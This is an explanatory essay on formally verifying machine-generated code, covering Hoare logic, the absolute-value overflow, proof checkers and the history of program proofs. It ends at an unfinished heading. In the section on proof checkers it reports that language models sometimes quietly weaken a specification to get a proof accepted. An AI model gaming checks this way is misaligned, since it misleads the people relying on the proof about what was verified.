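# Formal verification of machine-generated code compared with informal human review

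## What it means to check a program by proof or by reading

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked logic, that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. Most software ships without it, after programmers run the code on some examples and a colleague reads the change. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering, but he described it as still mostly limited to research projects and uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft.

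A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, written in a form that a machine can check the program against. A program is correct only with respect to a specification. For example, a function that returns the position of the smallest number in a list can be judged right or wrong only once someone has said what it should return.

In *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin*, Blanchard (2020) uses that function to distinguish three kinds of bug. The code may break the rules of the programming language, such as by reading past the end of the list. It may follow those rules but violate the specification, such as by skipping the last number. Or it may meet a specification that omits something its author took for granted, such as which position to return when two numbers tie for smallest. Proof can rule out the first two kinds but not the third, because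 there the program does exactly what the specification requires. A system's desired properties and behavior often differ from its specification, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from that difference. The glossary entry for *formal verification* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists a system's "desired properties, behavior, or specification" as the thing to verify, as if these were the same.

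### A function with one bad input

The absolute value of a number is the number without its minus sign. In the language C, a function that computes it takes a few lines:

```c
int abs(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

The type `int` has 32 bits on most machines, so it can hold 2³² values. One of them is zero, which leaves an odd number of nonzero values. The usual encoding, two's complement, has one more negative value than positive, so the range is −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The smallest value, written `INT_MIN` in C, therefore has no positive counterpart. In Java, negating it wraps around to the same negative number. The C standard leaves the result undefined, so the compiler may do anything.

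A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Somebody testing `abs` might try 5, −5, 0 and a million, and every test would pass. A random input hits the one bad value, `INT_MIN`, about once in 4.3 billion tries. A laptop can try all 4.3 billion inputs in seconds, but a function with two `int` arguments has 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion pairs a second. A tester who knows about the edge of the range will try `INT_MIN` on purpose and find the bug. But Blanchard remarks that the cases nobody expects are generally the most dangerous, and he quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's dictum that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

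In code review, someone other than the author reads a code change before it is accepted. The reader judges the code by comparing it with an idea of what it should do. For absolute value, that idea comes from school, where every negative number has a positive counterpart, and the lines above match it exactly. OpenJDK's proposal *add Math.absExact* calls the negative result "surprising, but true" and the case easy to overlook. Java 15 kept the old function and added a second one that stops with an error on the value that causes it.

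The value does occur in practice. Filebeat, a program that forwards log files, can send its messages to Kafka, a message queue with numbered partitions. To pick a partition, it converts a key to a number, makes the number positive and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of partitions. A user's report on the maker's forum, *Filebeat kafka output hash.hash get negative partition cause stuck*, describes a key that produced 2,147,483,648, which as a signed 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648. Flipping the sign left the value unchanged. The remainder after division by 3 was −2, and because Kafka has no partition −2, Filebeat got stuck in an endless loop. Brown (2021) found the same loop in a live system and posted a key that reproduces it. The pattern is common enough that Error Prone, a tool that checks Java code, has a warning for it called *MathAbsoluteNegative*.

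Some mistakes with absolute values are easier to find. In version 0.8.2.0, Kafka's own absolute-value function gave wrong answers for negative numbers generally, which Li reported at the highest urgency in *org.apache.kafka.common.utils.Utils.abs method returns wrong value for negative numbers*. One test with −5 would have caught it. Other overflows go unnoticed for decades in code that anyone can read. Binary search, the standard way to look something up in a sorted list, uses the midpoint between two positions, and the obvious code for it, `(low + high) / 2`, goes wrong when the sum exceeds the largest `int`. *Deductive Proof using Frama-C* (Blanchard, 2025) opens with a short history that dates the first complete version of the algorithm to 1960 and the article that exposed this line in Java's standard library to 2006.

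### What a proof attempt does with the same function

To prove something about `abs`, a programmer first writes a contract for it. A precondition states what the code may assume when it starts, and a postcondition states what it must guarantee when it ends. The notation that joins the two to a program is called a Hoare triple. Blanchard's tutorial begins with postconditions only: the result is at least zero, it equals `x` when `x` is zero or more, and it equals −`x` otherwise. Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, proves all three.

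That first proof succeeded even though the function still has its bug. Blanchard had not yet switched on the check for runtime errors, and without it the tool treats −`x` as if it always gave the same result as in ordinary arithmetic. The proof was valid only under that assumption, which is false on real machines.

With the check on, the tool must also show that −`x` is no larger than 2,147,483,647 on the branch that computes −`x`. The only fact available there is that `x` is below zero. The proof fails because `x` could be −2,147,483,648 (`INT_MIN`), and negating that value exceeds the limit. Nobody had to think of `INT_MIN` beforehand. According to CppVerify's *Your first verified function*, that C++ tool rejects the function and also reports `INT_MIN` as the counterexample.

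Blanchard's fix is to add a precondition that `x` must be greater than `INT_MIN`. The function then passes verification, but every caller must prove that its argument meets the precondition. A call with 42 passes, while a call with an unknown number `a` fails until the caller proves that `a` cannot be `INT_MIN`. In Filebeat no such proof was possible because the key could produce that value, so a verifier using this contract would have flagged the line that later hung.

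Java's maintainers took a different approach. Their documentation states that the absolute value of the smallest integer is that same negative integer, and OpenJDK's code is the plain one-line version, so the function has no bug by its own specification. This is legitimate because the behaviour is documented, but it also shows how easily one can "fix" a program by editing the statement of what it should do. No tool can determine whether such an edit corrects the specification or only makes the proof succeed. Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013) warn their students in *Proof of Programs with Frama-C* that a contract must reflect the informal specification and that nobody should change it just to get a proof through.

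A failed proof does not always mean that the program has a bug. Frama-C marks a goal as undecided when its provers lack a needed fact or run out of time. Some undecided goals are unavoidable, because Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide automatically, for every program, whether it meets a given specification. Blanchard's lecture presents the available methods as different compromises forced by this theorem. Testing does not cover all inputs. Deductive proof, the kind discussed here, is not fully automatic, so somebody has to supply the steps that the tool cannot find, especially for loops.

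### Who states, who proves, who checks

In verification by machine-checked proof, a person states the specification, and a person or a program writes a proof that the code meets it. A proof checker, a small program that implements little more than the rules of logic, then accepts the proof only if every step follows.

Checking is far easier than finding, and an example from Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, is small enough to follow by hand. Take four statements about two facts, x and y:

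1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The claim is that the four statements cannot all be true. Suppose x is false. Statement 1 then forces y to be true, which makes statement 2 false, so x must be true. But if x is true, statement 3 forces y to be true, which makes statement 4 false. A checker that receives these two steps, each with the numbers of the statements it uses, doesn't have to search for a proof. It only fills in the values and confirms that each step ends in a contradiction. The result is the same whether a logician or a random text generator produced the steps.

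Nobody needs to trust whoever wrote a proof, because a proof checker rejects invalid ones. Kleppmann considers proof-writing one of the best uses of language models for this reason. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a blog post of April 2026, a compiler researcher describes leaving an AI system alone for hours with a proof about a compiler and returning to find whole parts of it finished and accepted by the checker.

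There are two main kinds of verification tools. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, lets people or machines write proofs and checks them mechanically, normally with a small core called the kernel. An automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, turns annotated code into logical formulas and tries to prove them without step-by-step help. Automated verifiers take less work to use but require more trust. As Philipp explains, Verus passes its formulas to the solver z3 and accepts a function when z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning z3 found no way for the code to break its specification. Verus does not check a proof of that result, and z3 has had dozens of bugs that could make such a result wrong.

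The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For Lean, the list under the heading *Trust* in a guide to its checker includes the soundness of the logic, the program that checks the proof (the kernel), and the hardware and operating system underneath. Anyone who runs the compiled program must also trust the compilers that produced it. The list omits the often elaborate software that helps to construct proofs, because the kernel checks whatever that software produces. The model of the machine is also part of the base, as the first proof of `abs` showed. The definition in IEEE's *Formal verification* includes the same restriction, since the guarantees hold "within the assumptions of the formal model".

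A proof checker does not remove the need to check the specification itself. CppVerify's lesson on `abs` has a single postcondition, that the result is at least zero, so a function that returned 7 for every input would satisfy it. This hardly matters in a teaching example, but a machine rewarded for getting proofs accepted could exploit such a gap, and the blog post on compiler proofs reports that language models do sometimes quietly weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that a proof is only as good as the statement it proves and that formal statements are also hard to read, so reading the specification more carefully helps only up to a point.

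The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes how to check a proof from an untrusted source. The person who wants the result writes a "challenge" file containing the statement with the proof left blank, and the other party sends back a solution. A tool called comparator then confirms that the statements match exactly, including the definitions they use, that the proof uses no unapproved axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it. In its strictest mode, comparator uses several independently written kernels. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", a label that determines which precautions to take and implies nothing about the AI's intent. Even if a proof passes these checks, the manual says, a person may have written the wrong statement in the challenge file.

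Proof changes what people have to read. In Philipp's project, a human reviews each specification, and nobody reads the generated code or the proofs. Whether this is better than reading the code depends on whether the specification is shorter or clearer than the code, which is true for sorting a list but much less obvious for a payroll system.

### Code that nobody watches being written

An unattended agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps without a person reading each step. Stripe's *Minions* describes one in use at the payments company. An engineer posts a request in a chat channel. Without further human contact, the agent writes the change on an isolated machine, runs the automatic checks, goes through the company's main test suite at most twice, and hands over the finished change. By the second part of the account, Stripe was accepting more than 1,300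 such changes a week, which people still reviewed.

Some teams have dropped human review as well. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports on a group whose agents write code from specifications and test scenarios and revise it until the results are satisfactory, without any human looking at the code. If one of those agents writes a three-line `abs` that fails on `INT_MIN`, the error will be caught before release only if a person or another agent included a test case that exposes it.

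Kleppmann thinks that AI-written code needs proof so that people can stop reviewing it, and that AI will soon make proof cheap. Either claim could be true without the other, so they raise separate questions. The first is whether code written by unattended agents needs proof more than code that people wrote and read. The second is whether programmers can now get that proof, for software of ordinary size, at a price they would pay.

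## Hoare's method of proving programs, 1949 to 1978

The contracts that Frama-C checks go back to a method that Alan Turing sketched in 1949, Robert Floyd generalized in 1967, and Tony Hoare reduced to a few rules in 1969. The rules fit on one page, and a person can use them to prove a small program correct by hand.

### From checking a sum to checking a program

Turing's *Checking a large routine* (1949), a talk at the conference that opened the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, begins with the example of adding five four-digit numbers. Someone given only the answer has to check it in one sitting, because each column depends on the carry from the column before. If whoever did the sum also writes down the total of each column, the checker can take the columns in any order. For one column, the checker only has to confirm that 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29. A small addition at the end combines the column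 totals.

Turing wanted programmers to do the same for their programs. They would write down what should be true of the stored numbers at chosen points, and a checker would confirm each step separately. His example computed factorials (the product of the numbers from 1 to n) by repeated addition, with one loop inside another. He also asked the programmer for a quantity that decreases as the program runs and reaches zero when it stops, so that the checker could confirm that the program does stop. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software*, reproduces Turing's text and describes Floyd's paper, eighteen years later, as a rediscovery of the same idea.

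Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart. He gave each box a verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that if the proposition on the arrow into the box holds, the one on the arrow out holds too. If all these conditions are true, each proposition is true whenever the program reaches it, however many steps that takes. Floyd credited the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. He also saw that the programmer need only write a proposition at each entrance and one inside each innermost loop, because a computer could fill in the rest and try to prove the result.

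People mostly write programs as text, and some programs, such as those with recursive procedures, do not fit easily into a flowchart. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare adapted Floyd's flowchart method to text. He modelled his system on axiomatic geometry and gave an axiom or a rule for each way of building a program in a very small language.

The rules are about statements of the form `{P} C {Q}`, now called Hoare triples. A triple means that if the precondition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For example, `{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}` is a true triple, where `:=` gives the variable on the left the value on the right. Hoare wrote P{Q}R, with the braces around the program, Q. According to *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019), the later notation replaced his because it lets people insert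 further assertions into the program text.

### The rules

In the table, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". The expression Q[E/x] stands for Q with E in place of every x.

| Rule | Given | Conclude | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | nothing | `{Q[E/x]} x := E {Q}` | `{x + 1 ≤ 10} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}` |
| Sequence | `{P} C₁ {R}` and `{R} C₂ {Q}` | `{P} C₁; C₂ {Q}` | `{x + 1 = 4} y := x + 1; z := y {z = 4}` |
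| Conditional | `{P ∧ B} C₁ {Q}` and `{P ∧ ¬B} C₂ {Q}` | `{P} if B then C₁ else C₂ {Q}` | `{true} if x < 0 then y := −x else y := x {y ≥ 0}` |
| While | `{P ∧ B} C {P}` | `{P} while B do C {P ∧ ¬B}` | `{x ≤ 10} while x < 10 do x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10 ∧ ¬(x < 10)}` |
| Consequence | `P → P′`, `{P′} C {Q′}` and `Q′ → Q` | `{P} C {Q}` | `{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x > 0}` |

The assignment rule works backwards from the postcondition. For x ≤ 10 to hold after `x := x + 1`, the same condition with x replaced by x + 1 must hold before it, that is, x + 1 ≤ 10. This works because `x := E` gives x the value of E, so whatever should be true of x afterwards must already be true of E. A forward rule stating that x = E holds after `x := E` fails for `x := x + 1`, because no number equals itself plus one. Floyd's forward rule avoids this by adding a clause that some earlier value of x existed, but each further assignment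 adds another such clause. Hoare's rule needs only substitution. Apt and Olderog trace this backward rule to the doctoral thesis of James King, also from 1969.

The sequence rule joins two pieces of program at a shared assertion R. In the table's instance, R is y = 4.

For a conditional, both branches must establish the same postcondition, and the proof of each branch may assume the outcome of the test that led to it. Hoare's 1969 paper has no such rule, and Apt and Olderog trace the first one to Lauer's 1971 work. The table's example is again the absolute-value function, whose first branch requires that −x ≥ 0 whenever x < 0. This step fails for `INT_MIN` on a real machine.

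In the while rule, P is the loop invariant, a statement true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. If one pass preserves P, so does any number of passes, including none. The loop ends only when its test B is false, so both P and ¬B hold when it ends. In the example, x ≤ 10 and ¬(x < 10) together imply x = 10.

The consequence rule allows a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition than the one already proved. For example, `{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x > 0}` follows from `{x + 1 = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 4}`, because x = 3 implies x + 1 = 4 and x = 4 implies x > 0. This is the only rule that depends on facts about numbers as well as the form of the program, and this affects what the method can prove.

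### Division by repeated subtraction

Hoare's example is a program that finds the quotient q and remainder r of x divided by y. It repeatedly subtracts y and counts the subtractions, a method he called "trivial but inefficient".

```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;
    q := q + 1
```

The invariant is x = r + y·q, which means that the amount left (r) plus the amount subtracted so far (y·q) equals the original number (x). For x = 17 and y = 5, the loop makes three passes.

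| Passes completed | r | q | r + y·q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 + 0 = 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 15 = 17 |

The loop then stops because 5 ≤ 2 is false, with quotient 3 and remainder 2. The invariant does not hold in the middle of a pass. For example, after the first subtraction r is 12 and q is still 0, so the sum is 12. The while rule allows this because it requires only that the invariant hold again at the end of the pass.

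Hoare's twelve-line proof covers every input, whereas the trace covers only one. The proof is given here with q + 1 where he wrote 1 + q.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `true → x = x + y·0` | arithmetic |
| 2 | `{x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0}` | assignment |
| 3 | `{x = r + y·0} q := 0 {x = r + y·q}` | assignment |
| 4 | `{true} r := x {x = r + y·0}` | consequence, lines 1 and 2 |
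| 5 | `{true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q}` | sequence, lines 4 and 3 |
| 6 | `x = r + y·q ∧ y ≤ r → x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1)` | arithmetic |
| 7 | `{x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1)} r := r − y {x = r + y·(q + 1)}` | assignment |
| 8 | `{x = r + y·(q + 1)} q := q + 1 {x = r + y·q}` | assignment |
| 9 | `{x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1)} r := r − y; q := q + 1 {x = r + y·q}` | sequence, lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | `{x = r + y·q ∧ y ≤ r} r := r − y; q := q + 1 {x = r + y·q}` | consequence, lines 6 and 9 |
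| 11 | `{x = r + y·q} while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1) {¬(y ≤ r) ∧ x = r + y·q}` | while, line 10 |
| 12 | `{true} whole program {¬(y ≤ r) ∧ x = r + y·q}` | sequence, lines 5 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 5 show that the two opening assignments establish the invariant, and lines 6 to 10 show that each pass preserves it. The easiest way to find lines 7 and 8 is to start with the invariant at the end of the loop body and substitute backwards through the two assignments. This gives the formula x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1). Line 6 shows that the formula was already true at the start of the pass, because the right-hand side multiplies out to r − y + y·q + y, which is r + y·q. Nearly all the other steps are routine, and Hoare conceded that the proof, "like all formal proofs", was "excessively tedious".

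Hoare was also careful about machine arithmetic. All his variables are nonnegative, and the two arithmetic lines rely on nine axioms that he chose because they hold both for ordinary whole numbers and for the limited range in a computer. The axioms hold largely regardless of whether the machine stops, stays at its maximum or wraps round to zero when a result is too large. If a program depends on one of these behaviors, its proof needs an extra axiom, such as max + 1 = 0, which the programmer has to list as a precondition. Blanchard's first proof of `abs` lacked such a precondition.

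### Inputs on which the proof is true and the program is useless

The precondition in line 12 is `true`, so the proof covers every input, including y = 0. With x = 17 and y = 0, the test 0 ≤ 17 succeeds, the program subtracts 0, and r is still 17, so the loop never ends and q increases forever. The postcondition would require r to be both 17 and less than 0, which is impossible, but the triple is still true because it only covers what holds if the program finishes.

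A proof of this kind establishes partial correctness, which means that if the program finishes, its result meets the postcondition. Total correctness also requires that the program finish. The difference matters in practice because a program that hangs, as Filebeat did, can still be partially correct.

Hoare himself pointed out that his method did not prove termination. He left it out partly because an endless loop is only one reason a program may fail to finish. A program may also exceed the range of its numbers, the size of the store or a time limit, and a proof that rules these out depends on the particular machine. He advised proving that there are no endless loops and otherwise relying on the machine to give a warning when it abandons a program.

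Another weakness is that the specification allows a wrong answer when x is negative. Hoare assumed nonnegative variables, but most programming languages would accept a negative x, and the twelve lines are equally valid for ordinary integers. If x = −3 and y = 5, the program sets r to −3 and q to 0, finds that 5 ≤ −3 is false, and stops. The postcondition holds, since −3 is less than 5 and −3 = −3 + 5·0. But a remainder on division by 5 should lie between 0 and 4, so the right answer is quotient −1 and remainder 2. Hoare described his postcondition as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness.

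Both problems go away with a stronger precondition, x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0, and a postcondition that also requires r ≥ 0. The proof then needs a stronger invariant, and Apt and Olderog use r ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ x = r + y·q. This invariant holds at the start because r equals x. Each pass preserves it because the loop subtracts y only when y ≤ r, so r cannot fall below zero.

To prove that the loop ends, we can use r as Turing's decreasing quantity. Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and the invariant ensures that r never goes below zero. In the trace, r fell from 17 to 12, 7 and 2. In 1976, Owicki and Gries published a version of Hoare's while rule with two added requirements, that the quantity must decrease in each pass and that the invariant must imply it is never negative.

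Such a quantity is sometimes harder to find. In Turing's factorial program, each new pass of the outer loop resets the inner counter, so he proposed 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k, where r and s are the outer and inner counters and k marks the position in the flowchart. The large multipliers make one step of the outer loop outweigh the reset of the inner one. Floyd generalized the idea to any ordered set without infinite descending sequences, and used pairs of numbers for division. Filliâtre, in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, rechecked Floyd's examples with a modern tool and noted that the pairs were more complicated than the program needed.

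A program can satisfy even the corrected triple by overwriting the numbers it should divide. If it sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1, the postcondition holds, since 0 ≤ 0 < 1 and 0 = 0 + 1·0. Apt and Olderog discuss the same difficulty for addition. The usual remedy is to name the initial values in the precondition, as x = x₀ ∧ y = y₀, and to write the postcondition in terms of x₀ and y₀, which the program cannot change.

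### Turning a program into formulas

Hoare's rules can be used to check a proof, but they do not show how to find the assertions between statements. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, gave a way to calculate most of them. The weakest precondition of a program C and a postcondition Q, written wp(C, Q), is the condition that holds for exactly those starting states from which C is certain to finish with Q true. For `x := x + 1` and the postcondition x ≤ 10, the precondition x = 3 is sufficient, but the weakest one is x ≤ 9.

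For programs without loops, the calculation is mechanical:

- wp(`x := E`, Q) is Q[E/x], as in Hoare's assignment rule.
- wp(`C₁; C₂`, Q) is wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q)), so one starts with the last statement and works towards the first.
- wp(`if B then C₁ else C₂`, Q) is (B → wp(C₁, Q)) ∧ (¬B → wp(C₂, Q)).

The third line is the ordinary two-branch case of a more general definition in Dijkstra's paper. He used the calculation to derive programs along with their proofs. Suppose that m should become the larger of x and y, so that the postcondition is (m = x or m = y) ∧ m ≥ x ∧ m ≥ y. Substituting x for m reduces this to x ≥ y, so the assignment `m := x` needs the guard x ≥ y. By the same calculation, `m := y` needs the guard y ≥ x. The two guards cover every case, so the program is complete.

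For the division program with its corrected postcondition, the weakest precondition is x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0. For any other integers x and y, the program either runs forever or stops with a negative remainder.

Once a programmer has supplied the invariant and the decreasing quantity, the same substitutions turn the whole program into a short list of verification conditions. For division they are:

1. The opening assignments establish the invariant: `x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 → x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ x = x + y·0`.
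2. Each pass preserves it: `r ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ x = r + y·q ∧ y ≤ r → r − y ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1)`.
3. It gives the desired result when the loop ends: `r ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ x = r + y·q ∧ ¬(y ≤ r) → 0 ≤ r ∧ r < y ∧ x = r + y·q`.
4. Each pass lowers r: `y > 0 → r − y < r`.

No assignments or loops remain in these formulas, so a program that handles only logic and arithmetic can try to prove them. Automated verifiers send formulas of this kind to such programs, called solvers. If the solver proves all four formulas, the division program is totally correct.

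### Why somebody has to invent the invariant

Loops also have a weakest precondition, but its definition does not give a usable formula. Dijkstra defined it in stages, according to how many passes the loop may take. For a positive y, the division loop finishes with no passes if r < y, with at most one if r < 2y, with at most two if r < 3y, and so on. For r = 17 and y = 5, the first of these conditions to hold is r < 4y, which matches the three passes in the trace. The weakest precondition for the loop to finish is therefore the infinite statement "r < y, or r < 2y, or r < 3y, or …". A person can see from the pattern that the loop always ends, but a mechanical procedure that only adds one case after another never reaches the end of the list.

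An invariant replaces the infinite list with a single statement, but somebody has to think of it. Dijkstra wrote his paper partly to find out which parts of programming are routine and which need what he called "invention". He found conditionals reasonably straightforward, but each loop required inventing an invariant and a decreasing quantity.

A statement that stays true every time a program runs can still fail the while rule, so recording what stays true during runs is not enough. In the division program, with x ≥ 0 and y > 0, the statement q ≤ x is true after every pass because the quotient never exceeds the number being divided. But the rule requires each pass to preserve the statement from every state in which q ≤ x and y ≤ r, including x = 3, q = 3, y = 5 and r = 100. One more pass from there makes q equal to 4, which is greater than x. The program can never reach that state, but q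 ≤ x does not exclude it. Proving q ≤ x therefore requires adding the stronger statement x = r + y·q, which connects q to the other variables.

A useful loop invariant must be weak enough to hold when the loop starts, strong enough to imply the postcondition when it ends, and detailed enough that if it holds before a pass, it can be proved to hold afterward. A tool can check a proposed invariant for these properties by trying to prove the verification conditions. Finding a candidate is an open-ended search, and programmers have recently begun using language models to do it.

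### How much the rules can prove

A set of rules like Hoare's is sound if every triple it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true triple. *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* (Cook, 1978) examines both properties for a small language with conditionals, loops and procedures that do not call themselves.

The rules alone are incomplete. The triple `{true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}` is true, and the assignment rule gives `{0 ≠ 1} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}`. Deriving the first triple from the second requires the fact that 0 ≠ 1, which no rule for programs supplies. Adding axioms for arithmetic can never fully close this gap, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no mechanical system can prove all the true statements of arithmetic without also proving false ones.

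Cook's solution was to separate reasoning about programs from reasoning about numbers. Suppose a proof may use any true statement about numbers without proving it, and the assertion language can describe the states that a program can reach. Then Hoare's rules can prove every true partial-correctness triple for programs built from assignments, sequences, conditionals and loops, a property called relative completeness.

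The hard part of the argument is showing that every loop has a suitable invariant. In the version in Winskel's textbook chapter *Completeness of the Hoare rules*, the invariant is the loop's weakest precondition, in a variant that does not require the loop to finish. To write it as one finite formula, the chapter uses a technique of Gödel's to encode the program's whole sequence of states as a pair of numbers. Such a formula always exists, but it is impractical to give to a solver, and Apt and Olderog call its use as an invariant "an overkill".

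Cook's theorem shows that this simple language needs no further rules about programs. If a tool based on the existing rules fails to verify a correct program, it lacks either an assertion (usually an invariant) or a proof of some fact about numbers.

No tool can prove every true triple. The triple `{true} C {false}` means that if C finishes, something impossible holds, so it is true exactly when C never finishes on any input. A tool that proved every true triple would be able to confirm this for every program that never finishes, and computability theory shows that no procedure can do so. Rice's theorem extends the limit to other properties of what programs compute. Particular programs can still be proved correct, as the twelve-line proof of the division program shows.

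The history of these theorems also shows that proofs on paper can contain errors. Cook remarked that published rules for procedure calls "often (in fact usually)" had technical bugs, and that his own earlier versions did too. He found some of the bugs while trying to prove the rules sound. His 1978 paper still contained a mistake in its treatment of local variables, even though readers had checked his proof informally. In his model of the language, a newly declared variable could take on the value left behind by an earlier, discarded variable. This made some triples true that the rules could not prove, and Cook published a correction in 1981.

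### Pointers

Hoare's 1969 paper listed pointers among the features that "present real difficulty". A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a memory location, and two pointers may hold the same address. Writing through one can then change what a program reads through the other. Hoare's search-and-replace rule misses such changes because the second pointer's name doesn't appear in the assignment. Separation logic, which O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang developed around 2001, deals with this by adding a connective, ∗. The assertion P ∗ Q means that the memory splits into two parts with no address in common, with P true of one and Q true of the other. For example, (x ↦ 21) ∗ (y ↦ 42) means that x and y point to different cells, which contain 21 and 42. The central rule, the frame rule, lets anyone who has proved `{P} C {Q}` conclude `{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}`, as long as C changes none of the variables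 in R. If a proof shows that some code sets x's cell to 7, it follows from the frame rule that y's cell still contains 42. Programmers can therefore verify a piece of code by describing only the memory it uses. O'Hearn later extended this to programs whose parts run at the same time.

### Hoare's verdict after forty years

In 1969 Hoare thought that proving programs would eventually be worth the effort. He estimated that testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, and he listed a lost spacecraft and a world war among the possible consequences of an error. But he wrote that proving programs would be hard "even for programmers of high caliber" and would not spread until much more powerful proof techniques became available.

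Hoare wrote *Retrospective* (2009) for the fortieth anniversary of his 1969 paper. When he left industry for a university in 1968, he recalled, he expected that the research would occupy his whole working life and that industry would not widely use its results before he retired. Both expectations had come true when he retired in 1999. He then joined Microsoft, where he was surprised to find programmers routinely using assertions for a different purpose, to make overnight tests stop close to where something went wrong.

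Hoare had not foreseen the advance in automatic proof. He reckoned that the algorithms had become at least a thousand times more efficient since 1969, and that computers had improved about a thousandfold in each of capacity, speed and cost. He "crudely" multiplied these gains to get a factor of a trillion. He thought that verification researchers by then found it easier to use the proof tools than to do without them, but this does not show that the same was true of ordinary programmers.

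Others had meanwhile disputed whether program proofs could work at all, but the mistake Hoare admitted was setting proof in opposition to testing. He had expected tests to become less and less effective as programs grew. He now thought he had misunderstood why testing works. In his new view, tests succeed because they "test the programmer, not the program", and rigorous testing soon drives error-prone programmers out of the profession. He had come to see proof and testing as mutually supporting ways of gathering evidence. He also expected that engineers would always find some properties too expensive to specify, and that testing would be adequate and cheaper for those properties.

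## The dispute over whether program proofs could work, 1969 to 1996

John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp, had greater hopes for proof than Hoare did in 1969. He wanted it to replace debugging altogether. His talk abstract *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985) compared trying a program on examples to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers, and called the practice "a mathematical disgrace". He said he had last given the talk in 1962. Another of his abstracts, *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education* (1978), proposed that programmers should prove that a program meets its specification, and that a computer should check the proof and, as far as possible, write it.

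### A proved program with seven errors

Some of the first published proofs turned out to be wrong. A well-known example is the informal proof that Peter Naur published in 1969 for a short text-formatting program. Naur was experienced, and *Nomination of Dr. Peter Naur for the ACM Turing Award* (Brinch Hansen, 2002) lists program assertions, which Naur called "general snapshots", among his pioneering contributions.

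The program receives words separated by blanks or newlines and lays them out in lines. It may break a line only where the input has a blank or newline, and it must fill each line as far as possible without exceeding a fixed maximum length. It collects letters in a buffer and writes the word out when it reaches the next blank or newline. If the input is "to be" with nothing after the last letter, the program writes "to" and leaves "be" in the buffer.

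Gerhart's *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976) includes a paper written with Yelowitz that lists this error and several others. The program could print extra blanks and line breaks at the start, and it had no explicit way to stop. The written argument also relied on an assertion that the character before the word in the buffer was a blank or a newline, which is false for the first word unless the text begins with one.

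Ralph London, an advocate of program proving, corrected one error in the program and proved several properties of the new version, including that it never stored a letter outside the buffer and that it placed each word correctly on its line. But he proved this only for the words that the program wrote out. He did not prove that it wrote out every word, and it still lost the last one.

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), a paper defending testing, Goodenough and Gerhart counted seven errors in the program. They partly blamed Naur's specification and wrote a longer, more careful one. *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of a 1985 article by Bertrand Meyer, describes the flaws Meyer found in their version. The specification required the output to match the input up to the point of an error, for instance, but left open whether that point was the last acceptable letter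 or the last acceptable word. A reader also found slips in one of the paper's program listings, which led to a printed *Correction to "Toward a theory of test data selection"*.

Gerhart also criticized her own thesis, which contained a proved program for magic squares, square grids of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. She had forgotten to specify that the grid must contain each of the numbers from 1 to N², so a program that fills it with zeros meets the specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz describe a professor who set the same incomplete problem as homework and received that program from a student. They recommended looking for the shortest absurd program that satisfies a specification before trying to prove anything.

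They did not think such errors discredited proof, and they attributed most errors in proved programs to mistakes about what to prove. In the Naur case, a mechanical checker would have rejected the false assertion about the first word but accepted London's theorems, because the theorems were true.

### Whether anyone would read the proofs

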